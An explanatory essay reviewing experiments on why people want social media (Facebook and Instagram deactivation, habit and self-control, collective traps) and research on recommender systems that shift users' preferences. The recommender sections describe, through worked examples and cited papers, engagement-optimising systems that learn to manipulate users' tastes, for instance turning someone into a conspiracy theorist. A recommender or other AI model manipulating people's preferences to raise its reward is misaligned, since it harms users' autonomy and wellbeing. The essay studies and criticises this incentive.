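Several weeks after the experiment, the people who had stayed off Facebook were still using the app about 11 minutes a day less than the comparison group, a reduction of 22 per cent. To measure how much people still wanted Facebook, Allcott and colleagues asked both groups, before and after the first four weeks, how much they would have to be paid to stay off it for a second four weeks. The comparison group's answers show how much valuations would have changed without the break. The break lowered them by up to 14 per cent,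 so someone who would otherwise have wanted $100 might now want about $86.

Most of the desire to use Facebook therefore remained after a month without it. Allcott and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rest faded because people lost the habit or because they learned that life without Facebook was nicer than they expected.

Oddly, people felt better without Facebook but still wanted a lot of money to stay away. Mood isn't the only thing people care about, and a woman might put up with some anxiety to see pictures of her grandchildren. But the anchoring experiments are a reason not to take her price too literally. The results also leave out people who wanted $102 or more, who may be the ones Facebook benefits most.

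### A larger trial with Instagram

Before the 2020 presidential election, some of the same economists ran a much larger experiment with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom had spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers paid a randomly chosen 27 per cent $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and paid the rest $25 to stay off it for one week.

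Everyone thus abstained for the first week, and the comparison shows the effect of five more weeks. The final survey asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. For those who answered right after the six weeks, this period didn't include the first two weeks, when any withdrawal should have been worst.

People's emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.041 without Instagram. Averaged over both platforms, the improvement is comparable to 3.8 per cent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result wasn't statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they tested. Women aged 18 to 24 improved more without Instagram, by 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

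So on average, people who left either platform were no worse off after several weeks, and perhaps slightly better off. But tracking software on some participants' phones showed that about three-quarters of the time saved by leaving Facebook, and all the time saved by leaving Instagram, went to other apps. Someone who leaves Instagram can still scroll through TikTok in bed, so the experiment shows how much Instagram adds when its rivals are available, and hardly anything about how she would feel without any of them.

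Fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the study, and those who did may have been unusually willing to leave. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but the agreement gave the independent academics the final say over the analysis and the text.

### Separating habit from self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested for both habits and self-control problems. People with a self-control problem use an app more than they would have chosen in advance, such as when they plan to spend ten minutes on it and stay for an hour. But someone may use an app every evening out of habit and be perfectly happy about it.

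The experiment followed 1,933 American adults for about three months in 2020. An app on their Android phones recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes a day at the start.

To measure habit, the researchers randomly chose a quarter of the participants to receive a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. The table shows how much less they used the six apps than the other participants did.

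| Three-week period | Reduction in minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Before the bonus began | 5 |
| While it was in force | 56 |
| Just after it ended | 19 |
| The next three weeks | 12 |

Once the bonus had ended, both groups had the same reasons to use their phones or not. The remaining difference must come from their earlier behaviour, so it is good evidence of state dependence. The cause might still be learning, as with Facebook, but an unexpected discovery seems unlikely because participants had predicted fairly accurately, before the bonus began, that they would keep using the apps less after it ended.

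The participants didn't act much on that prediction, whereas the families in West Bengal started washing their hands more in advance. Allcott and colleagues found only 12 per cent of the early reduction they would expect from people who took full account of their habits. Most of the reduction they did find came soon after the announcement, whereas people who were planning ahead should have cut down most just before the bonus started. The participants seem to have understood their habits but ignored them when deciding whether to pick up the phone, unlike Becker and Murphy's rational addicts.

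To measure self-control, the researchers independently gave 60 per cent of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people had to set their limits in advance. In most versions, anyone who reached a limit had to wait before extending it or couldn't extend it at all. A person with a strong habit but no self-control problem would gain nothing from the tool, because they could stop when they had had enough.

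Nobody paid participants to use the limits, but 78 per cent still had limits that restricted their use in the last weeks of the study. On average, the tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, although roughly half of that time went to other apps. Participants would give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. This suggests many of them didn't fully endorse their desire to use the apps.

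*Digital Addiction* combines the two results in a model. In a simplified version, for someone who ignores how today's use will affect tomorrow's habit, it comes to this:

use today: *x* = (*ξ* + *ζs* + *γ* − *p*) ÷ *b*

stock of past use tomorrow = *ρ* × (*s* + *x*)

Here *s* is the stock of past use, *ζ* is how strongly it increases demand, and *ρ* is how much of it carries over. *γ* is the temptation of the moment, *p* is the cost of an hour's use, *b* is how fast the apps' appeal falls with use, and *ξ* covers everything else that makes them attractive. The bonus raised *p*, because users lost $2.50 for every hour they spent on the apps. When the bonus ended, *p* returned to zero but *s* was still low, so how quickly use recovered reveals *ζ* and *ρ*. The limits, which people set before the temptation arose, show the effect of removing *γ*.

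Temptation and habit reinforce each other. Each minute a person gives in to adds to the stock, which makes them want more later. Suppose that every extra minute of regular use makes them want another 0.54 minutes. Then 22 minutes of temptation grow to:

22 ÷ (1 − 0.54) = 48 minutes a day

I chose 0.54 to make the arithmetic match the paper, whose full model also gives 48 minutes, or 31 per cent of use. The estimate depends on the assumptions that the limits remove all temptation and that habits fade at a steady rate. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, and think the tool would have had less effect without this help.

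The 31 per cent is the average share of use that people wouldn't have chosen in advance. It doesn't measure how much of the desire the apps created, because an app could create a desire that its users fully endorse or exploit a weakness they already had. The effect also varied widely between participants, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

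*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, puts the cost of this overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States. It compares this with estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. If both figures were right, users would gain far more from social media than they lose by overusing it. But such valuations are based on how much each person would have to be paid to leave while everyone else stays.

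### A want created by other users

A student may stay on TikTok mainly because her friends are on it. She would want a lot of money to leave by herself, yet she might be glad if nobody had it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with American college students. It found that TikTok and Instagram had positive value by the usual measure, which is based on what users would need to be paid to leave alone, but negative value once the effect on people who don't use them was counted.

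The researchers asked students how much money they would want for giving up a platform for four weeks under three conditions: leaving alone, leaving after the researchers had offered the other participating students at their university money to leave too, and leaving together with all participating students. Under the third condition, students could also say that they would pay for it to happen. For comparison, the researchers asked a separate group about map apps. The table gives the average payment that users wanted, with a minus sign where they would have paid.

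| | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Leaving when others have had the offer too | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Everyone leaving together | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |

Among TikTok users, 60 per cent would pay something for everyone to leave, as would 46 per cent of Instagram users.

A student whose answers match the TikTok averages would pay $24 for a month in which neither she nor the others use TikTok. If we set the value of that month at $0, her present situation, with everyone on TikTok, is worth −$24 to her. She would need $55 to leave alone, so being the only one off it is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. She would need $39 to leave once the others had gone, so being on it without them is worth $39.

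| | Other students use TikTok | Other students have left |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −$24 | $39 |
| She doesn't | −$79 | $0 |

Using TikTok is her better choice in both columns, but she would be better off if everyone stopped than if everyone carried on. Economists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. The earlier formula for relief fits it neatly, if the month when nobody uses TikTok stands in for never having been exposed:

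relief = net benefit + created deficit

$55 = −$24 + $79

The deficit that coffee creates is in the drinker's body and passes if she abstains long enough. This student's deficit comes from what her friends are doing. She could stay off TikTok for a year and still miss out on their jokes, because her circumstances have changed, not her tastes.

Other students' use also hurts her much more than it makes her want the app. It costs her $79 if she stays off and $63 if she joins in. The $16 difference is how much the other students add to her desire for TikTok, and she would still want $39 to leave if they had gone. People outside her university would still be using it, so the influence of other users in general may be larger. For some students, the desire seems to depend entirely on others. 92 per cent of TikTok users wanted payment to leave by themselves, but only 72 per cent did when the researchers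 had made the others an offer too.

Self-control problems can't easily explain both of her prices. A student who only wanted help quitting shouldn't need $55 to leave by herself. But a user can have self-control problems and also fear missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who would prefer a world without their platform why they still used it. Among Instagram users, 76 per cent mentioned the fear of missing out and 11 per cent mentioned addiction. Among TikTok users, the figures were 40 and 33 per cent.

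Bursztyn and colleagues found signs that other people's purchases also create wants for luxury goods, as Galbraith would have expected. In a separate survey, 44 per cent of people who owned a luxury brand said they would prefer a world without it, though the question was hypothetical.

### How much weight the prices can bear

The prices students gave for social media weren't purely hypothetical, but few students can have expected their answers about everyone leaving to count. The researchers said they would carry out a shutdown only if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university, and that one student chosen at random would then decide for everyone. They didn't recruit that many at any university. In the Instagram survey, students put the chance of a shutdown at about 45 per cent on average, and those who thought it more likely favoured it more, which suggests that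 disbelief didn't produce the result.

The maps comparison is more troubling. Bursztyn and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that students wanted payment for everyone to give up maps, since this shows that their questions don't automatically produce negative values. But the price still fell by $32 between leaving alone and leaving together, even though hardly anyone uses maps to keep up with friends. The fall was $53 for Instagram, so only $21 of it is specific to Instagram. If the $32 came from the way the researchers asked, the corrected price for everyone leaving would be:

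Instagram: −$6 + $32 = $26

TikTok: −$24 + $32 = $8

Both are positive. Some of the $32 may reflect a real dislike of seeing other people on their phones, in which case this correction is too large. The conclusion that the average user would be better off without these platforms depends on how much of the $32 reflects that dislike.

The Instagram average of −$6 is weak evidence. It comes from only 235 users, its margin of error runs from about −$20 to $7, and the median user wanted $10 for everyone to leave. The evidence for TikTok is much stronger, with 371 users and a margin from about −$34 to −$14. But when students were asked directly whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57 per cent of Instagram users, which reverses the ranking by price. This may be because the prices concern a month on campus while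 the direct question concerns the whole world. It may also be another case of preferences that depend on how the experimenter asks.

All the participants were students, and only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to join a possible deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent would prefer a world without Instagram, a smaller share than among those who agreed. The prices therefore probably make the platforms look worse than they are for students as a whole. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Product market traps in social media* that many users benefit from the platforms and want them to exist. They also disclose that some of them founded a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together.

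Students may also have been wrong about how bad it would be to leave while others stayed. The student in the example expects to lose $55 worth of well-being, but people who actually left Facebook or Instagram while others stayed felt slightly better on average. Most of them were older than students, and mood doesn't capture the full value of an invitation or a shared joke. Still, perhaps people stay partly because they overestimate how much they would miss. If so, some could escape the trap without waiting for their friends to leave.

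### Removing social media from a whole age group

None of these experiments took an app away from all of a participant's friends at once. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) studied the reverse, Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005. According to Allcott and colleagues, they found that it worsened students' mental health. Their study comes much closer to a never-exposed comparison than paying existing users to leave, because neither the students without access nor their classmates had ever had the habit. But Facebook had no news feed then, so the effect of today's platforms could be quite different.

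Minimum-age laws could provide a newer test. In 2024, Australia passed a law that bars children under 16 from having accounts on the major platforms. If children want social media mostly because their friends have it, they should want it less when their friends lose it too, whereas a desire that comes from their own past use should take time to fade. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song warn that such laws are hard to enforce and may push children towards less regulated sites. They also note that some young people use social media to find others like themselves who live far away.

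Comparing Australians just under 16 with those just over it could miss most of the effect of Australia's under-16 social media ban, because the ban would affect both groups. They sit in the same classrooms, and a sixteen-year-old whose friends are mostly fifteen would lose much of what she used the apps for. A better study would compare changes among Australian teenagers with changes among teenagers in similar countries that have no such law. It would also record what is on the Australians' phones, since some of them will lie about their age.

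Researchers could also learn from voluntary agreements. In the United States, parents who sign the Wait Until 8th pledge promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when they are about 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families from the same grade and school have signed. Researchers could compare grades that just reached ten with grades that stopped at eight or nine, where the parents were probably about as keen but had no agreement to rely on.

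Most Australian teenagers who lost an account had already used one, so studying them would reveal little about whether people who had never used social media would want it. Researchers could learn more from younger children who reach 16 without ever having had an account, by measuring how many open one and whether they spend as much time on it as 16-year-olds who have had one since they were 12.

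## Recommender systems: models, simulations and field measurements

When a sixteen-year-old opens her first account on a video site, what she watches affects what the site shows her, which may in turn affect what she comes to like. After a year the feed will probably suit her well, but her viewing record could look much the same whether the site has learned her taste or moved it towards something the site can easily supply.

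A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts or products each person sees. Companies usually train it to increase engagement, such as clicks or minutes of viewing. Some use reinforcement learning, which searches by trial and error for the policy (the rule for choosing what to show) that produces the most reward over a long period. If changing people's tastes raises total reward, the search can find a policy that changes them, even if nobody at the company thought of doing so.

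### How changing users can pay

Suppose a site has two types of user and two kinds of video, and people watch for this many minutes a day (the numbers are invented):

| User | Shown gardening videos | Shown clips of people quarrelling |
|---|---|---|
| Gardener | 20 | 10 |
| Quarrel fan | 5 | 40 |

Ten days of quarrel clips turn a gardener into a quarrel fan, and nothing turns him back. The site could use a matching policy, which shows each person whatever their type watches most, or it could show everyone quarrel clips. Quarrel fans watch 40 minutes a day under both policies. Over 30 days, a gardener watches:

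matching: 30 × 20 = 600 minutes

quarrels only: (10 × 10) + (20 × 40) = 900 minutes

The second policy does worse at first and catches up on day 15. Training would therefore produce matching if it rewarded only the next day's viewing, but quarrels if it rewarded a month's viewing. By the end of the month, every gardener has become a quarrel fan, watches twice as much as he used to, and gets what he now prefers.

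### Predicting a shift and penalising it

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies estimate such changes before they release a new recommender. An induced preference shift is a change in a user's preferences that the system causes, measured against how they would otherwise have developed. The method works like this:

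1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders offered people and what they chose.
2. Train a neural network to estimate each person's next preferences from their history. The network never sees preferences directly, so the test is whether its estimates predict the person's next choice.
3. Simulate the new recommender. The network estimates a user's preferences, the simulation draws a choice from them and adds it to the history, and the process repeats.
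4. Simulate the same users with a baseline recommender, and compare.
5. Train the new recommender with a penalty for moving users away from the baseline.

The ideal baseline would be how people's preferences would develop if they could see and take in everything on the site. Nobody has data on such people, so Carroll and colleagues use a recommender that picks items at random.

The penalty takes the form of two extra terms in the reward. The items a user chooses count once by the preferences he has at the time, once by those he started with, and once by those he would have had under the baseline. If random videos would have left the gardener's taste alone, and all three terms have equal weight, the two policies score:

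matching: 600 + 600 + 600 = 1,800

quarrels only: 900 + 300 + 300 = 1,500

Matching now wins, because quarrel clips were worth only 10 minutes a day to the man he was.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. These tastes started close together. In two regions of the circle, users chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage there. The table gives the average value of what users chose, first for recommenders that looked one step ahead and then for those that planned for the long run.

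| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By baseline preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned for the long run raised engagement by 31 per cent and drove users into one small part of the circle. Their final choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, but not as far.

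The penalty kept users much closer to both reference points. The penalised recommender's high total proves little by itself, since the researchers trained it to maximise that total. Engagement fell by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

In those runs the researchers knew exactly how the simulated users' tastes changed. When they trained the recommenders on a learned model of the users instead, the penalised system still scored much higher, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two systems correctly, but it put the unpenalised system's total at 7.17, more than twice the true value, which made the harmful recommender look much safer than it was.

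Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which a recommender could perform better by shifting users' tastes, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders do this in practice. The simulation is good evidence that this incentive can lead a recommender to shift tastes, but it does not show how often that happens.

### Which preferences should count?

A penalty on every departure from a baseline also penalises changes that people would welcome. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, looked for an objective that distinguishes welcome changes from unwelcome ones and didn't find one. In their model, how a person rates an outcome depends on a state of mind that the AI system's actions can alter.

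Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can either show conspiracy theories or leave alone. Bob currently rates being shown one at −100. Once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further one at +100. If the system's reward is Bob's rating at each moment, three rounds give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the total reward from converting him becomes positive in the third round.

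The paper also proves a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If the best average reward is higher after the change than without it, a policy that maximises reward over a long enough period will cause the change. The gardener example meets this condition, since 40 minutes a day is more than 20.

Limiting a recommender system to short-term planning isn't a reliable safeguard. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces the user's trust in the site later, and a system has to plan further ahead to account for that loss. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods.

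Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose ratings they count:

| What the system maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Ratings by the person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Ratings by the person at the end | Ignores what everyone but the final self thought of the influence |
| Ratings by the person at the start | Can hold people to wants they would have outgrown |
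| Ratings by the person they would have become without the system | Can't help people do better than that, and may still influence them badly |
| Ratings at each moment, but only if the system changes nobody | Often leaves little to do but nothing |
| Ratings for the next step only | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Ratings by one "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
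| Ratings by every self the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

A system that maximises a person's initial preferences can still have an incentive to change them. The paper shows this with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then rates every day of it at −10.

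The last objective in the table, which the paper calls ParetoUD, requires that:

expected value of the policy ≥ expected value of doing nothing, for every set of preferences the person could reach

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one possible self without making things worse for another. This allows influence only if all the selves accept it. Bob's two selves disagree completely, so the system has to leave him alone.

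The mathematics can't show whether a change is welcome. If the site in the invented example had shown people opera instead of quarrels, all the numbers could stay the same, and many people would approve. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, since the influence on him can seem desirable if the story changes but the pay-offs don't. They also acknowledge that their model can't directly express a preference about being influenced, such as that of a gardener who would hate to become a fan of quarrels.

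### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want and propose to limit by how much. Let θ(*t*) be a person's preferences at time *t*, *π* the system's policy, *π*₀ a baseline policy, and *d* a measure of distance. The gap between the two is:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(average θ(*t*) under *π*, average θ(*t*) under *π*₀)

A policy is acceptable on this count only if:

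Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ*max at every *t*

Suppose a taste of 0 means wanting only gardening videos and 1 means wanting only quarrels. A man's taste stays at 0.2 under the baseline, but moves to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 over three weeks under the site's policy. The gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6. If *B* is 0.5 and *δ*max is 0.3, the policy breaks the first limit because the total is above 0.5, but stays within the second because no single gap is above 0.3.

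Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit in their formula to control the speed of change, but as written it only caps the size of the gap, so a sudden jump to 0.3 in the first week would pass. Under the first limit, a small permanent change counts for more the longer it lasts. A daily gap of 0.01 is hardly noticeable but uses up a budget of 0.5 in fifty days. And if researchers average over many users, a feed that drives half of them to 0 and half to 1 would show no gap from a baseline that leaves everyone at 0.5.

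Kanwal and Tran also propose other limits, such as on how far people would reject the outcome in retrospect and on how much the system adds to their false beliefs. These might distinguish a taste for opera from a taste for quarrels better than a limit on the amount of change.

### Compared with what?

None of these methods can work without a baseline, and the gardener shows how much depends on it. Under the penalised reward, matching beat quarrels by 1,800 to 1,500 on the assumption that he would otherwise have stayed a gardener. Now suppose that a rival site would have turned him into a quarrel fan within ten days anyway. Judged by the preferences he would have had in that case, the scores are:

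matching: 600 + 600 + 300 = 1,500

quarrels only: 900 + 300 + 900 = 2,100

The penalty now favours changing him. A company could defend almost anything it does to its users by choosing a bad enough rival as the baseline.

ParetoUD depends just as much on what "doing nothing" means. If it means a blank screen, worth 0 to everybody, then both kinds of video are an improvement for both of the man's possible selves, and the site may show him quarrels all day. If it means listing new videos by date, and half of them are quarrels, then doing nothing is worth 15 minutes a day to the gardener and 22.5 to the quarrel fan. More quarrels would make the gardener worse off and more gardening would make the quarrel fan worse off, so the site may show only the half-and-half mix.

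Even a random recommender, which seems more neutral, may change what users want, because it samples from the site's catalogue. If nine in ten videos show quarrels, random picks may turn gardening fans into quarrel fans. The company also influences the catalogue through what it pays creators to make.

The starting point of the comparison also matters, because people who have used a site for years may have changed already, and a forecast that begins today would miss most of what the site did to them. Carroll and colleagues suggest inferring people's likely initial preferences from their later choices, then simulating a different recommender from their first day. This is a software version of the never-exposed comparison, though it faces Heckman's problem of telling acquired tastes from earlier ones.

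Using a person's earlier preferences as the baseline avoids guessing what they would otherwise have wanted, but it can hold them to outdated preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates people whose personal AI assistants gradually learn their values and pull them towards what the assistants have learned so far. If a woman's view on some question moves from 0 to 1 while her assistant's record of it is still 0, a pull of strength 0.2 draws her back to 0.8 at the next step. When society changes and the assistants adapt slowly, the simulated people can get stuck with values that no longer suit their circumstances. These results come from the model's assumptions, not from observations of people, but they are a reason not to treat someone's past preferences as the standard.

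Kanwal and Tran admit that a no-intervention baseline doesn't suit cases where people's preferences are already moving towards something harmful, such as addiction or violence. They suggest that the right comparison depends on the setting, so for educational software it might be a human tutor. That is sensible, but whoever picks the tutor has already decided what kind of influence is good. Researchers can at least repeat their analysis with several baselines. If a feed changes people compared with random picks, posts in date order and a rival's feed, the result is much harder to attribute to the choice of baseline.

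### When the site says how much you will like it

Some sites show a predicted rating next to each item. Psychologists have shown that even irrelevant numbers can affect how much people offer for a product, and a predicted rating seems more relevant than most numbers.

In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known sitcom. They gave most participants a made-up prediction, supposedly from a recommender system, that they would rate the episode either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. The table shows the average ratings participants then gave.

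| When and how people saw the prediction | Prediction of 4.5 | Prediction of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 |
| Before, from a system said to be in early development | 3.08 | 2.83 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22. The difference in the last row of the table wasn't statistically significant, so people seem to have treated the prediction partly as information and discounted it when they had reason to distrust the source.

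The prediction had about the same effect whether viewers saw it before or after the episode, and seeing it afterwards could not have changed how funny they found the jokes while watching. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the prediction probably influences people when they are working out their answer. So the experiment is good evidence that a site can change what viewers say about a programme, but rather weak evidence that it can change how much they enjoy it.

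The effect also appeared with real predictions. In a second experiment, with 197 people, a working recommender predicted how much each person would like a show they hadn't seen, and the researchers displayed that prediction, the prediction plus 1.5, the prediction minus 1.5, or nothing. Ratings were 0.40 higher after an inflated prediction than after the true one, and 0.12 lower after a deflated one. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each point added to or subtracted from the prediction raised or lowered the rating by about 0.35 points.

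This is a problem because sites use people's ratings to check and improve their predictions. If a prediction is one point too high and pulls the rating up by 0.35, the site will measure an error of 0.65, and its predictions will seem more accurate than they are. In a later experiment by the same team (*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*), showing predictions as graphics instead of numbers reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

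None of these experiments followed up with participants a week later. *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013) included a delay of a few days, though it tested explanations rather than predicted ratings. People said how likely they were to listen to various musicians after seeing different kinds of explanation, such as how many of their friends liked the musician. When they later heard the music, their ratings didn't differ significantly between the kinds of explanation. Their expectations also predicted their ratings poorly, with a correlation of only 0.17. This suggests that the way a site presents something can get people to try it without much affecting whether they like it.

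### Experiments and audits on real feeds

What people see on a real site depends on their tastes and may also change them, so researchers need a way to separate the two effects. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports an experiment that did this on a film-recommendation platform. The site already estimated how much each user would like each film, so the researchers could take films with similar estimates for the same user and recommend some of them at random. Recommending a film increased how often people watched it, by more than drawing attention to it alone would. That fits discovery, in which people learn from the recommendation that a film is likely to suit them, but watching one more film doesn't show that they have developed a new taste.

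On YouTube, the main worry has been that recommendations lead people towards extreme politics. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tested this with automated accounts that first watched the same videos as real users, so that YouTube would treat them alike. Some accounts then kept copying the user's real viewing, while others only followed recommendations. Following recommendations led to less partisan viewing on average than copying the user, especially when the user was among the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When an account with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos.

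So those users were seeking out more partisan material than YouTube was offering them. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view from the browsing records of about 1,200 Americans. Most views of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment, and many of them subscribed to the channels. YouTube rarely recommended such channels to anyone else. But an automated account has no tastes to change, so it can show what YouTube offers to someone with a given history, but not how years of watching affected the person whose history it copied. Both studies also used data from after 2019, when YouTube changed its recommendations.

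Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with nearly 9,000 people on a site that looked like YouTube and used real videos and recommendations. They randomly assigned participants to receive either balanced or politically slanted suggestions. The suggestions affected what people watched but had little effect on their opinions about policy. Each person's exposure was short, so the result is stronger evidence against quick changes of opinion than against slow ones.

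The largest experiments on Facebook also found little effect on political attitudes. In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmically ranked one for three months, in a sample of more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, and what they saw changed considerably, but their political attitudes didn't change measurably. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the content Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of their eight main measures of attitudes.

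The fall in time spent suggests that ranking accounts for a good part of people's use of Facebook, but it doesn't show whether ranking does this by serving their tastes or by changing them. Critics have also pointed out that Facebook's ranking was not typical at the time, because the company took emergency measures against misinformation around the election.

A bigger limitation is that these experiments switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years. Any effect it had already had on people's tastes or on their lists of friends and pages would remain both in the group that lost the algorithm and in the group that kept it.

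In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. Some users had already been on each feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. Switching it on increased engagement and moved people's views on several political questions in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

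The researchers found a likely reason for the difference. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these accounts after the algorithm was switched off, so it continued to affect their date-ordered feeds. An experiment that only switched the algorithm off would have suggested that it had no effect, which is a good reason to interpret the null results from Facebook cautiously.

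This is probably the best field evidence so far that a feed can have a lasting effect on what people choose to see. But the people who started with the date-ordered feed had chosen it, which makes them unusual, and some of them had surely used the algorithm before. People also forget which accounts they follow, so part of the effect may have lasted because they never changed their settings, not because their desires had changed. Seeing who unfollows the activists when X offers to clear the list would help separate these two explanations.

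Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) showed that the content of a feed can change how people feel as well as whom they follow. They used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. People who saw fewer hostile partisan posts became about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more became about two points colder. The researchers did the ranking themselves, so the result doesn't measure the effect of X's own algorithm.

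### What twelve seconds of attention mean

A recommender could serve the wrong tastes even if it changed nobody's. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) argues that recommenders frustrate people's second-order desires because they learn mainly from behaviour. A simplified ranking formula quoted in the paper gives a predicted comment three times the weight of a predicted like, and a predicted share ten times. The formula subtracts points for probable clickbait, but has no term for whether the person would approve of wanting the post.

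Suppose someone scrolls past one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds. They may have enjoyed it and want more, or it may have caught their eye even though they think such videos are a waste of time. They may have hated it, or looked away because their spouse was talking to them. The system records twelve seconds in every case. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of preference data in general, arguing that it can't separate what a person values from impulse, addiction or social pressure.

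Brown's conclusion that recommenders work against people's second-order desires "by design" goes a little too far. If attention were unrelated to what people approve of wanting, recommendations would miss those desires about as often as random picks do. They would do worse only if the system favoured things people wish they didn't watch. This may well be true of some material, but researchers have to check whether it is.

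Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 800 Twitter users in 2023 on posts that the platform's engagement-based algorithm had chosen for them and posts they would have seen in date order. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so engagement is some evidence of what people want. But they didn't prefer its political posts, which were angrier and more hostile to the other side. Engagement therefore seems to be a worse guide to what people want in politics than elsewhere. Asking people whether they want to see a post doesn't quite measure whether they approve of wanting it, but it comes closer than counting clicks.

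The obvious remedy is to ask people what they want, and Brown recommends giving users more control over their feeds. Their answers may depend on how the site asks, as with any other preference, but steering a feed through behaviour alone is hard. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a woman who wants calm music while she works, on a site that maximises listening time. Once music is playing she can't easily stop, and her favourite singer, who distracts her, would keep her listening for longer than calm music would. If she would listen to the singer for 40 minutes and calm music for 10, she has to decline the singer more than three times out of four before calm music becomes the better choice for the site. Only a user who thinks far enough ahead will find this worth the trouble. In the model, an extra button that lets her say she isn't interested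 makes steering much easier, even though pressing it is a small nuisance.

Recommendations can also help people understand what they want. Brown describes a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian or bisexual characters. This looks like discovery, since the suggestions drew her attention to something about herself that she then thought over.

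But Brown also imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills up with posts for conservative Muslim women. She infers that she must be behaving like a conservative, and starts to avoid her conservative relatives. In fact the site may be showing her these posts only because of where she lives in London. Her new desire to avoid them would then rest on a mistake about why she saw the posts, and a line of text explaining the recommendation might be enough to remove it.

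## Chatbots that seek a relationship with the user

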